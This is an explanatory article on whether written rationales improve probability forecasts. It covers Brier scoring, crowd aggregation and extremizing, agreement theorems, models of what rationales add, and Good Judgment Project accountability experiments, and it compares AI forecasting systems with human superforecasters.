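# Do written rationales improve forecasts, and should AI forecasters have to give them?

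## Forecasts, crowds and rationales: the background

Judgmental forecasting means estimating the probability of a future event by weighing the evidence rather than using a fixed statistical model. Intelligence analysts, economists and hobbyists on public websites all do it, and in the last few years large numbers of AI systems have started to as well. The forecaster answers a question with a probability, such as 70%, and often attaches a rationale, the written reasons for that number. The outcome soon shows how good the number was, but it is much harder to tell what the rationale contributed and whether anyone would forecast worse without it.

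### Scoring a forecast

A forecast of 70% cannot turn out simply right or wrong, so researchers grade it with a scoring rule. The usual one is the Brier score, which meteorologists first used for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

Someone who gave 70% to an event that happened scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If the event did not happen, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Lower is better, 0 is perfect, and anyone can get 0.25 on every question by answering 50%. (Some papers add the squared errors for "yes" and for "no" together, which doubles all these figures.)

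When forecasts are scored by squared error, forecasters do best to report the probability they believe. Suppose the true chance of an event is p and the forecaster reports f. The expected score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which rearranges to (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when f equals p. For example, suppose the true chance is 70% on each of ten questions, and seven of the events happen. A forecaster who reports 70% every time averages 0.21. One who exaggerates and reports 90% averages 0.25, the same as someone who reports 50% every time.

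No forecaster can avoid the other term, p(1 − p), and it differs from question to question, so a low score may reflect skill or just easy questions. To account for this, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, score the median of the eleven forecasts that other people made just before a given forecast, then subtract that forecast's own score. A positive result means the forecaster beat the crowd on the same question at about the same time.

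Luck also complicates comparisons of forecasters. Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by people with outstanding track records ("superforecasters"), compared their forecasts for 16 US Senate races with prices on the betting site Polymarket, both taken from the day before the November 2026 election. *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports average Brier scores of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket, counting Alaska, then undecided, as a win for Mary Peltola. In Iowa, the superforecasters had given the eventual winner a 52% chance and the market 43%, which works out to scores of 0.23 and 0.32. That one race accounts for about two fifths of the gap between the averages. Most comparisons of forecasters need hundreds of questions, far more than the 16 used here.

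Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated at 80% if about 80% of the events given that probability happen. Calibration is worth having, but a well-calibrated forecaster can still be uninformative. Suppose 50 of 100 questions resolve "yes". A forecaster who answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. Another forecaster says 80% on half the questions, 40 of which resolve "yes", and 20% on the other half, 10 of which resolve "yes". This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but has a better score, 0.16, because the answers separate likely events from unlikely ones.

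### Combining forecasts

The simplest way to combine several people's forecasts of the same event into one number, called an aggregate, is to take the mean or the median. Suppose five people say 10%, 60%, 65%, 70% and 75%. The mean is 56% and the median is 65%, because the 10% forecast lowers the mean much more than the median. If the event happens, the mean scores 0.194 and the median 0.123, while the five individual forecasts score 0.249 on average.

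The Brier score of the mean forecast is never worse than the average of the individual scores. It equals that average minus the variance of the forecasts, which is their average squared distance from the mean. Here the variance is 0.055, and 0.249 − 0.055 = 0.194. The more the forecasters disagree, the bigger the mean's advantage over their average score. The mean can still do worse than the best forecaster, as it does here, where the person who said 75% scored 0.063.

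More elaborate aggregates give extra weight to people with good track records, or extremize, which means moving the combined number away from 50%.

### What counts as a rationale

A rationale is the text a forecaster submits with a probability for others to read. Take an invented question: will a certain parliament pass its budget by June 30? One forecaster might write:

> My forecast is 30%. The budget passed by this date in 3 of the last 12 years, so I start at 25%. The coalition has a working majority this time, which it usually lacked, so I raise that to 40%. But with five weeks left, the finance committee has not scheduled a vote, so I lower it to 30%. If the committee sets a date before June 10, I would go to 60%. Passage by the lower house alone does not count.

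And another:

> 90%. The prime minister has promised it, and everybody I talk to is fed up with the delays. They'll get it done.

The first forecaster starts from a base rate (how often such things happen), adjusts for what is different this year, checks the question's exact terms and says what would change the number. The second takes a politician's word at face value and adds an anecdote. Karvetski and colleagues use a language model to score rationales for sixty patterns, which include most of these habits under names such as "Statistical Reasoning", "Conditions to Update", "Source at Face Value" and "Personal Anecdote". If the budget passes anyway, the second forecaster will have the better score. A rationale that looks like the first can also be wrong on every point, and Karvetski and colleagues note that a detailed or persuasive explanation need not be accurate.

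With AI systems, two other kinds of text are easy to confuse with a rationale. A chain of thought is the text a language model generates before its answer. It is often very long, and users may never see it. An after-the-fact explanation is what a model or a person writes once the forecast is fixed. A rationale can be a tidied version of the chain of thought or an after-the-fact explanation with little connection to it, and the reader usually cannot tell which.

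The role a rationale plays in a forecast depends on how the system produces its number. Metaculus, a forecasting website that runs tournaments for people and for bots, prompts its in-house bots to write down the time remaining, the outcome if nothing changes, and a scenario for each answer before giving a probability. The text can therefore influence the number. Many stronger systems are more complex. GreeneiBot2, which won Metaculus's spring 2026 bot tournament, combines several runs, according to its maker's description. If the final number is the median of five runs, each with its own reasoning, then no single text produced it, and any one rationale shown to a user is a selection or a summary. Similarly, some people work out their view as they write, while others decide quickly and then find reasons.

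### The ACE tournament

Most of the evidence about human rationales comes from Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), a program launched in 2010 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community. IARPA's program page, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation*, describes the aim as making intelligence forecasts more accurate, precise and timely by finding better ways to "elicit, weight, and combine" many analysts' judgments.

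IARPA ran a contest over four seasons, from 2011 to 2015. Five research teams recruited thousands of volunteers, who answered about 100 questions a year on political, economic and social events. Every day the teams sent their combined forecasts to an independent evaluator, who compared their Brier scores with those of a benchmark, the unweighted average of forecasts from a separate group. According to a US government case study, *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, IARPA had asked for an improvement of more than 50% over the state of the art. After two years the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers and their colleague Don Moore, was about 70% better than the benchmark, a larger gain than the other four teams achieved combined.

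The project achieved this with several methods at once. It gave more weight to people who had been more accurate in the past, then moved the combined forecast further from 50%, so that an average of 70% might become 90%. A one-hour online course made individual forecasters about 10% more accurate. The project also identified its best performers, the original superforecasters. Its volunteers were not representative of the public. About 60% had graduate degrees, and many spent dozens of hours a week on forecasting for a couple of hundred dollars a year in gift cards.

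IARPA (2017) counted millions of forecasts when it announced the release of the project's data. Karvetski and colleagues count 424,764 rationales in the same records, on 498 questions. Most of the forecasts have no rationale because the project encouraged forecasters to explain themselves but did not require it. People who write rationales may be more diligent or better informed to begin with, or may write mainly when they have something to report. If their forecasts are better, the writing may not be the cause. Only an experiment that assigns some people to write and others not to can separate the effect of writing from these differences.

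### How accurate AI forecasters have become

An AI forecaster is usually a language model inside software that searches for news, splits the question into parts and combines several attempts. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported that superforecasters were still ahead of every model on ForecastBench, the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark. The best model then was GPT-4.5, with a Brier score of 0.101.

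By July 2026 the superforecasters' lead had mostly gone. The institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from the superforecasters. The test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for the top system, from the company Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Researchers conventionally reject equality below 0.05. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Those questions call for more judgment than the benchmark's other half, which the institute generates automatically from data series such as stock prices.

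However, the human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024, and the institute covers the time since then with a statistical extrapolation that it admits gets less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* emphasizes this limitation and objects that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and hardly updated, whereas the company's own forecasters discuss and revise their forecasts. It also raises the concern that AI systems copy market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its input, and nobody has shown how far the newer systems do the same. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but these are fair points, and the institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

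Metaculus meets the complaint about stale human forecasts directly, because its ten professional forecasters answer the same questions as the bots in the same season, and it hides their forecasts from the bots. It compares the aggregate of the professionals with that of the ten best bots on its own points scale (not the Brier score), where zero means a draw and a negative number means that the professionals won. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the sequence:

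| Season | Bot team's score against professionals | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The professionals' lead in the summer, 0.26 points per question, had a p-value of 0.935. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance more than nine times in ten. A real difference is still possible. For the spring season, with 99 shared questions, Metaculus gave a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, which is consistent with a modest advantage for either team. The best individual people also remain ahead of the best individual bots. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

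The bots' standing also depends on which of them are included in the aggregate. All 274 together scored −12.08, far worse than the ten best, so a simple average clearly does not make up for having many weak forecasters in the group.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, goes further than either organization, claiming that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on ordinary questions. On these figures, it seems safe to say that AI equals them, but less safe to say that it beats them. He is more doubtful about AI's performance on conditional questions (if one party wins, how likely is a market crash?), on questions of cause and effect, and on forecasts of AI progress, where both top human and AI forecasters have repeatedly guessed too low.

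### Four questions about rationales

Whether rationales help depends on who or what they are meant to help. Writing one may make the writer more careful. Reading one may give other forecasters facts they lacked. A statistician or a program may use the texts to decide how much weight to give each forecast in the aggregate. Someone acting on an AI's forecast may use the rationale to judge whether to trust it. We can infer little about one of these uses from evidence on another.

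Reading rationales can improve people's individual forecasts while making the mean forecast worse. If the five people who said 10%, 60%, 65%, 70% and 75% read each other's reasons and settled on 50%, 52%, 54%, 56% and 58%, and the event happened, their average individual score would improve from 0.249 to 0.212. A researcher who looked only at individuals would report that reading rationales works. But the score of the mean would worsen from 0.194 to 0.212, because the disagreement that had kept it below the average individual score would be almost gone. With other numbers, both could improve. The result depends on whether people exchange real information or just move closer together.

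Rationales can improve an aggregate forecast without improving the judgment of the people who write them. If careless people write careless rationales, an aggregator can give their forecasts less weight. Writing could also make every forecast more accurate but produce rationales that all look equally good, in which case an aggregator couldn't use them to tell better forecasts from worse ones.

A cue that distinguishes good human forecasters from poor ones may not help a person who relies on an AI. Among human volunteers, mentioning a base rate may be a sign of effort, but a language model can write a fluent paragraph about base rates just as easily for a forecast of 30% as for one of 90%. The user's task also differs from the aggregator's, because the user needs to notice the particular occasions when a generally accurate system is wrong. If the AI is more accurate than its users, a rationale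 that makes them follow it more often will raise their accuracy, even if it doesn't help them spot its mistakes.

Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) already gives the public probabilities and reasoning from three AI forecasting companies, alongside forecasts by experts and the Metaculus community. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) argues that decision makers need reasons as well as probabilities, because a probability alone does not show why something is likely or what would make it less likely. He works with Preseen, one of the three companies, but the need he describes is real. Rationales can meet it only if they give the reasons that actually shaped the forecast. For example, if a system took its probability from a betting market, someone who changes a policy to remove the cause named in the rationale gains nothing.

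## Why reasons can carry information that numbers do not

A crowd would gain nothing from reading rationales if each probability already conveyed everything its author knew, as it does under some assumptions. In a passage that Econlib (2015) reproduces, the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson call another person's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows", and a famous theorem supports their view.

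### Reaching agreement with numbers alone

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proves a theorem about two people who start with the same prior, learn different things, and update by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. If their new probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Having the same prior means that they would give the same probabilities if they had the same information. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

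Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, showed how the two could reach agreement by taking turns announcing their probabilities, each revising after hearing the other. If the number of possible situations is finite, they agree after a finite number of rounds.

They do this by each working out what the other must have seen, rather than by splitting the difference. The following example is adapted from the textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022). A computer picks a whole number from 1 to 9 at random, and Bob and Carly forecast the chance that it is 3 or 4. Bob learns only whether the number is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Carly learns only whether it is in 1–4, in 5–8, or is 9. The computer has picked 1.

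1. Bob knows the number is 1, 2 or 3, so he says 1/3. He would say the same for 4–6, but not for 7–9, so everyone now knows that the number is at most 6.
2. Carly knows it is in 1–4 and says 1/2. With 5–8 she would have said 0, so everyone now knows that it is at most 4.
3. Bob says 1/3 again. If he had been in the 4–6 group, he would now be certain of 4.
4. Carly therefore rules out 4 and says 1/3 too.

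Bob never changed his forecast, and Carly learned from the fact that he repeated it.

This takes more than a shared prior. Bob and Carly each know exactly what the other might have learned, and they reason without mistakes. In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, Lederman identifies four assumptions that Aumann's proof uses but his theorem doesn't state. For example, it must be common knowledge which prior the two people share, and that both update by Bayes' rule. Lederman shows that if any one of the four is weakened in natural ways, people with the same prior can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. According to Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), much of the criticism of the theorem has focused on the shared prior.

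Other worries about the theorem are less serious. People rarely have perfect common knowledge, but *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (2025) describes an earlier result showing that if people have common belief to degree p, their probabilities differ by at most 1 − p. The conversation doesn't need to be long either. Aaronson proved that the amount of communication two people need to agree approximately depends on how close they want to get, not on how much each of them knows.

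### Agreement can leave evidence unused

Even when all the assumptions hold, two people can agree on a probability that is far from the one their combined evidence supports. *Review We Can't Disagree Forever*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a simple case. Alice and Bob each roll a fair die in private and forecast whether the two results match. Both say 1/6, whatever they rolled. They know that they agree, and exchanging more forecasts won't change either one. But if Alice tells Bob she rolled a 6, he knows whether the results match.

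Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis knew of this problem but argued that such cases are rare. In their setting, if the prior is chosen at random, then with probability 1 two people who exchange numbers once will reach the answer they would have reached by sharing all their information. The LessWrong post shows why by making the dice slightly uneven, so that the six faces come up between 16.4% and 17.0% of the time. Someone who rolls a 6 now says 17.0% and someone who rolls a 5 says 16.8%, so the other person can infer the roll from the number.

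This reply is good for ideal reasoners, but it hardly applies to people. To recover the evidence from a probability, the listener needs the exact figure and must know which figure each possible piece of evidence would produce. A forecaster who rounds to whole percentages would say 17% for most of the six faces. The post's author describes a human trying to decode such a number: "which implies ... umm ... I got nothing".

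Whether agreement is trustworthy depends on the kind of evidence people hold. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2022) proves that exchanging probabilities pools everyone's evidence if the pieces are independent given the outcome. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion when evidence has diminishing returns, so that each piece is less useful to someone who already has the other. The dice are the opposite case, because each piece is useless alone but decisive in combination. Forecasting questions can have this structure too. Suppose one analyst knows that a minister will resign if the court rules this week, and another knows that the court will rule on Thursday. Neither has much reason to change their own forecast of a resignation, so neither could tell from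 the other's number that the minister will resign.

An observer who sees only the numbers can also misjudge whether a discussion has finished. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) gives an example in which two perfectly rational people both say 25%, twice each, and then both jump to 75%. It also proves that any finite sequence of probabilities could come from two rational people, as long as nobody contradicts a claim of complete certainty. An outsider can therefore hardly ever show from the numbers alone that two forecasters are reasoning badly.

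### Two forecasts of 70%

The more common problem is that forecasters' evidence overlaps because they read the same news. The effect of this overlap is easiest to calculate in odds, the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 50% is odds of 1, and 70% is odds of 7/3. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio for each independent piece of evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event is going to happen than if it isn't. Someone who started at 50% and now says 70% has seen evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 7/3.

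Suppose two forecasters both started at 50% and both say 70%. If their evidence is entirely separate, the combined odds are 7/3 × 7/3 = 5.44. If they share a piece of evidence, this product counts it twice, so we have to divide by that evidence's likelihood ratio.

| Evidence the two forecasters share | Combined odds | Best aggregate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.44 | 84% |
| All of it | 2.33 | 70% |
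| One item, likelihood ratio 1.5 | 5.44 / 1.5 = 3.63 | 78% |
| One item against the event, likelihood ratio 0.5 | 5.44 / 0.5 = 10.89 | 92% |
| One strong item, likelihood ratio 7 | 5.44 / 7 = 0.78 | 44% |

In the last row, both forecasters have read the same story, which by itself would justify 87.5%, and each has found a different reason for doubt that cuts the odds by two-thirds. Each sensibly says 70%. Someone who knew both reasons for doubt would think the event probably won't happen.

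Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, make the same point with coins. A basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed one. Someone draws a coin at random, and two forecasters each see one flip of it come up heads. Both correctly give a probability of 2/3 that it is the two-headed coin. If they saw the same flip, the best aggregate is 2/3, and if they saw different flips, it is 4/5. Both forecasts are 2/3 in either case, so a formula that uses only the forecasts cannot give the best aggregate in both cases.

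Ideal reasoners who don't know how much their evidence overlaps have to compromise. In another example from the LessWrong post, a coin lands on its favored side 90% of the time, and the question is whether it favors heads. Two people each see one of two flips, chosen at random, and both see heads. After exchanging probabilities they settle on 94%, and exchanging more probabilities wouldn't reveal whether they saw the same flip. If they also mentioned which flip they saw, they would know to say 90% if it was the same one and 99% if it wasn't.

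### Extremizing as a guess about overlap

Extremizing, or moving an average forecast away from 50%, is the usual remedy when nobody has recorded the reasons. Satopää and colleagues explain that it often works because the average is too close to 50% when well-calibrated forecasters hold different evidence. Each forecast reflects only part of what the group knows.

One common formula replaces an average p with pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ), which raises the odds to the power a. For the two forecasters at 70%, the right value of a is 1 if their evidence is identical, 2 if it is entirely separate, and about 1.5 if they share only the item with likelihood ratio 1.5. *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* (Martinie, Wilkening and Howe, 2020) uses a = 2.5, which turns 70% into 89%. An earlier study of more than 2,000 forecasters of world events had found that this value worked best for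 crowds that included experts.

So anyone who picks a value of a is guessing how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps. A value that works on average can be badly wrong for a particular group or question. Teams of superforecasters often need little or no extremizing, according to *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015), because their members know a lot and have already shared it. In the last row of the table above, any extremizing would move the aggregate in the wrong direction.

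When there are many forecasts, the overlap in forecasters' information can be estimated from the numbers alone. Satopää and colleagues built an aggregator that does this, assuming that everyone knows equally much and every pair overlaps equally. It beat simple averaging on data from the ACE tournament. But they distinguish this "revealed" aggregator, which makes the best possible use of the numbers, from an "oracular" one that uses all the evidence behind them. Rationales could close some of the gap between the two.

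### A model of what rationales add

In *Tell Me Why*, Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues (2025) try to work out how much rationales would help. In their model, each expert's information consists of "atoms", pieces of evidence that each belong to a particular set of experts. With three experts there are seven kinds of atom: three held by only one expert, three shared by a pair, and one shared by all three. Expert t's signal, X_t, is the sum of the atoms that expert holds.

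The experts report one after another, and each sees all the earlier reports. A bare probability reveals only the sum X_t. A rationale reveals the atoms, so later readers can split the sum in two:

X_t = V_t + W_t

V_t is evidence that earlier experts already had, and W_t, the residual signal, is what expert t adds. The residual signals are independent given the outcome, so a reader can add them up in log odds without counting anything twice. In the earlier example, where the shared item has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the second forecaster's 70% is 0.85 in log odds, of which 0.41 comes from the shared item and 0.44 is new. Adding only the new part to the first forecaster's 0.85 gives 1.29, or 78%.

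To calculate how fast a crowd learns, Srinivasan and colleagues assume that the signals follow normal distributions. One expert's evidence moves the log odds toward the truth by τ on average, and any two experts share a fraction ρ of their information. With numbers only, t experts together move the log odds by

tτ / (1 + (t − 1)ρ)

on average, and this can never exceed τ/ρ. If experts share half their information, an infinitely large crowd is worth only two fully independent experts.

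With rationales, the first expert contributes τ and expert t contributes τ(1 − ρ)^(1 + (t − 2)α). The parameter α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly new experts run out of new things to say. Here is what the formulas give for ρ = 0.5, in multiples of τ:

| Experts | Numbers only | With rationales, α = 1 | With rationales, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
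| 5 | 1.67 | 1.94 | 2.28 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2.63 |
| No limit | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.71 |

When α is 1, rationales help the crowd reach the same accuracy faster, and when α is lower, they also raise the accuracy it can reach. Suppose everybody has read the same wire story and has a small finding of their own. The average of their forecasts mixes the story with the findings, and adding more people doesn't separate them, so a misleading story will distort the average however large the crowd is. If people give their reasons, a reader can count the story once and add up the separate findings.

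The comparison is a demanding test of rationales, because the reader who sees only numbers in this model knows ρ and discounts for it perfectly. Rationales still help whenever ρ is strictly between 0 and 1, but the model's assumptions nearly guarantee that they will. In the model, a rationale reveals everything the number does and more, and an ideal reasoner does better on average with more information. The size of the improvement is more informative than its direction, but it depends on values of ρ and α that nobody has measured for a real crowd.

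### Paying experts to explain themselves

Writing takes time, so Srinivasan and colleagues also ask how to motivate experts to do it. In their "deliberation mechanism", a supervisor reads the reports in order and announces an updated forecast after each one. Once the outcome is known, each expert receives a payment proportional to how much their report improved the supervisor's forecast, measured by the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. If an expert moves the supervisor from 60% to 70% and the event happens, the payment is ln(0.7/0.6) = 0.15 times a fixed rate. If it doesn't happen, the expert loses ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.29 times the rate. The supervisor's pay depends on the accuracy of every forecast they announce.

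On its own, this scheme would produce no rationales. An honest expert has already taken all the earlier reports into account, and the supervisor has no private information, so the supervisor adopts the expert's number. Giving reasons takes effort and doesn't change the expert's pay. Without reasons, later experts can't tell what is new in the report, and the supervisor's later forecasts are worse.

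The supervisor can solve this by committing in advance to ignore any report without a rationale. A bare number then doesn't change the forecast and earns nothing. If the payment rate is high enough to make up for the effort of writing, experts do best by including a rationale. The commitment has to be binding, because once a well-informed expert has sent in a bare 80%, the supervisor would score better by using it, and experts who expect that will stop writing rationales. In the model nobody ends up withholding a rationale, so the rule never loses any information. In a real tournament it could lose a lot, since most forecasts in the Good Judgment Project's data came without a rationale and would all have been ignored under this rule.

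The scheme is also much better at getting honest numbers than honest reasons. An expert who misreports the probability expects to lose money, but any rationale that supports the same probability earns the same payment. Someone who got to 80% through a private tip could instead write three paragraphs about opinion polls. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest also paying experts based on the accuracy of the supervisor's later forecasts, since only the true reasons help later experts avoid double counting. Their paper reports no experiments, which they name as a next step.

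### What the argument takes for granted

The model assumes that a rationale is a complete and accurate list of the evidence behind a forecast. Real rationales are selective, and people often don't know how much each consideration moved them. For AI systems, it is an open question whether the rationale has much to do with the forecast. The model also assumes that readers discount shared evidence perfectly, and whether people do this is an empirical question.

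Even when forecasters list their sources honestly, it can be hard to tell how much their information overlaps. Satopää and colleagues describe two forecasters who follow the same campaign speech, one attending to what the candidate says and the other to how the audience reacts. Their rationales might both cite the speech, and a reader who treated this as double counting would discard information. Two forecasters might also cite different newspapers that both relied on the same anonymous official, and a reader could then count the same evidence twice.

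But the model leaves out some benefits of rationales. It assumes that all forecasters share a prior, so it excludes those who are habitually optimistic or start from different base rates. *Learning to Interpret Forecasts* (2026) builds on earlier work by the economists Sethi and Yildiz, in which an opinion mixes evidence with the forecaster's own perspective, which others can't observe. A rationale that says "I start at 25% and raise it to 40% because of the new majority" separates the perspective from the evidence. The model's forecasters also make no mistakes. Real forecasters misread deadlines and confuse the lower house with the full parliament, and a reader can catch these errors in a rationale but not in a number.

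### Asking for a second number instead

If the main problem is shared evidence, there may be a simpler solution than asking for written rationales. Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, ask each person for an estimate and a meta-prediction, which is a guess at the average of everyone else's estimates. People who have private evidence expect others to lack it, so the difference between their two answers indicates how far that evidence has moved them.

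Suppose a large crowd is estimating how often a biased coin lands heads, and the true answer is 80%. Everyone sees the same sample of flips, half of which were heads, and an equally large private sample. The private samples average 80% heads, so people who weigh both samples equally give an average estimate of 65%. Adding more people doesn't correct this, because every estimate includes the unrepresentative shared sample. Now suppose each person also predicts the crowd's average estimate. Each expects the others' private samples to match their own estimate on average, so these predictions average 57.5%. The actual average estimate is 7.5 points higher, which shows that the private samples had a larger share of heads than the shared one. An analyst who knows that private samples make up half of each person's evidence can divide 7.5 by one half and add the resulting 15 points to 65% to get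 the true answer of 80%.

The analyst usually doesn't know that fraction. Palley and Soll's "minimal pivoting" adds the difference once, which here gives 72.5%. This correction is cautious because the full one is always at least as large. *Neutral Pivoting* (2024) proposes a stronger correction. In their coin experiments, Palley and Soll found that minimal pivoting helped most when the coin was close to fair and less when it was heavily biased.

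Martinie and colleagues compared several of these methods on 500 true-or-false statements from school science, using answers from 459 people recruited online. Their own method gives more weight to people whose estimate is far from their meta-prediction. Someone who says 90% and expects the crowd to say 55% gets a weight of 35, while someone who says 60% and expects 58% gets a weight of 2. Compared with the simple average, extremizing with a = 2.5 lowered the Brier score by only 0.004. The overlap-estimating aggregator of Satopää and colleagues lowered it by 0.016, and minimal pivoting by 0.024, or 0.032 when combined with extremizing. Martinie and colleagues' method, also combined with extremizing, lowered it by 0.066.

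This is a large improvement from one extra number, without any written reasons. But the questions were about settled facts, where some people know the answer and know that others don't. It is less clear that the method would work as well on elections or wars, where someone with an unusual view may be an expert or a crank, and both would expect the crowd to disagree.

Meta-predictions also require forecasters to know roughly what others know. Someone who mistakes a widely read newsletter for a private source will guess wrong about the crowd, and the correction will be wrong too. Forecasters must also answer before they see the crowd's average, which many forecasting websites display. And while a meta-prediction can help someone combining the forecasts, other forecasters learn no new facts from it. If one analyst knows about the minister and the other about the court date, no one will learn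 from a second number that the minister is about to resign.

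## Experiments in which people must justify their forecasts

A forecaster who writes down reasons might notice a missing base rate or a misread deadline and improve the forecast before anyone else reads it. Writing could also make a forecast worse if people convince themselves of a view they held only loosely. Psychologists have tested both possibilities, mostly in short laboratory sessions. The experiment closest to real forecasting ran for ten months in the ACE tournament.

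### Rewarding good reasoning or good results

In the tournament's last season, from August 2014 to June 2015, the Good Judgment Project randomly assigned 1,850 volunteers to three groups. It judged the outcome group only on accuracy, the process group only on how well they went about forecasting, and the hybrid group on both equally. Everyone first took the same 90-minute course, which taught them to look for comparison classes, adjust to news and review past mistakes. About two thirds worked in teams and the rest alone.

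Members of the process group received a monthly score out of 100. Half of it was based on habits that had been associated with accuracy in the three previous seasons, such as updating often and putting links in rationales. The other half came from trained forecasters outside the experiment, who rated how useful the rationales were and how well they applied what the course taught. On average, eleven people rated each rationale, without seeing the author's name or probability.

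The outcome group instead received Brier scores about three times a month, as questions closed. The process group learned how the questions turned out but got no breakdown of its accuracy until the season ended.

The researchers averaged each group's forecasts and scored the averages on 135 questions, using the doubled version of the Brier score.

| Group | Brier score of the average forecast |
|---|---|
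| Outcome | 0.277 |
| Hybrid | 0.297 |
| Process | 0.330 |
| Separate pool: outcome | 0.282 |
| Separate pool: no accountability | 0.411 |

The process group did significantly worse than the outcome and hybrid groups, and the outcome group's lead over it grew during the season. But among individual forecasters, the difference between the process and outcome groups was small. It only just reached statistical significance on the Brier score, and it disappeared when the researchers used the plain distance between forecast and outcome. Perhaps the process forecasters, who were all trying to follow the same guidelines, disagreed less and so gained less from averaging. The researchers do not report how much the forecasters in each group disagreed.

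The last two rows of the table come from people the project recruited separately, through press coverage. The gap between them is more than twice as large, but accountability may not be the reason. The forecasters without accountability also got no training or feedback, and the researchers caution that the two groups were not well matched. (They describe the assignment as random in one passage and as not random in another.) They do have evidence that training made little difference, because outcome forecasters who skipped the course scored 0.269, about the same as those who took it. They have no similar evidence about feedback. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation that Tetlock supervised, is another reason for caution. Many forecasting questions are both highly random and politically charged, and the dissertation reports that holding people accountable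 generally did not help on tasks with either trait and sometimes made their judgments worse.

These results don't show that writing a rationale makes a forecaster less accurate. Outcome forecasters could write rationales too, so the experiment compared different rewards rather than writing with not writing. The process group also didn't get regular accuracy scores, which may have hurt its accuracy more than the attention to rationales did. More of its members dropped out as well. Among those working alone, 78% of the process group stayed to the end, compared with 86% of the outcome group.

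The experiment shows that habits associated with accuracy can be the wrong thing to reward. In all three groups, people who reported using the methods from the course were more accurate. The process group had the strongest incentive to use those methods, yet it did worst. The researchers suspect that holding people accountable for following good practice discourages them from experimenting and learning what works. A simpler explanation is that careful forecasters add links and look up base rates because they are careful, and rewarding these habits leads others to adopt them without becoming more careful. The researchers concede that clearer guidelines or faster feedback might have improved the process group's results.

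### More persuasive, but no more helpful

The raters were also forecasters, and the project recorded whether they changed their own forecasts after reading a rationale. They did so 10.6% of the time for rationales from the process group, 9.9% for the hybrid group and 8.2% for the outcome group. The process and hybrid groups' rates were significantly higher than the outcome group's, so people who were held accountable for their reasoning wrote more persuasively.

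When raters changed a forecast, it became more accurate 85% of the time. The average improvement was about the same whichever group the rationale came from, so process rationales improved accuracy more in total only because they prompted more changes. The 85% probably overstates the rationales' effect. Forecasts tend to improve as a deadline approaches and news comes in, so some raters would have moved in the right direction anyway.

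The hybrid group's rationales were almost as persuasive as the process group's. Its members were individually as accurate as the outcome group's, though the average of their forecasts was slightly less accurate. An organization that wants readable reasons can apparently ask for them with little loss of accuracy, as long as it also scores the forecasts.

### How explaining an outcome makes it seem more likely

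In *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), Koehler reviewed studies in which people became more confident that a possibility was true, such as one team winning a game, after explaining or imagining it. Koehler argues that to explain a possibility, people temporarily assume it is true and check how well it fits the evidence. In doing so, they look for different information, read ambiguous facts in its favor and neglect the alternatives.

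Becoming more confident can make a forecast better or worse. Raising a forecast from 70% to 80% worsens the expected Brier score by 0.01, on the usual 0-to-1 scale, if the true chance is 70%, but improves it by 0.01 if the true chance is 80%. Koehler's findings are mainly a concern for people who are already overconfident and for anyone who has to explain one outcome and not the other.

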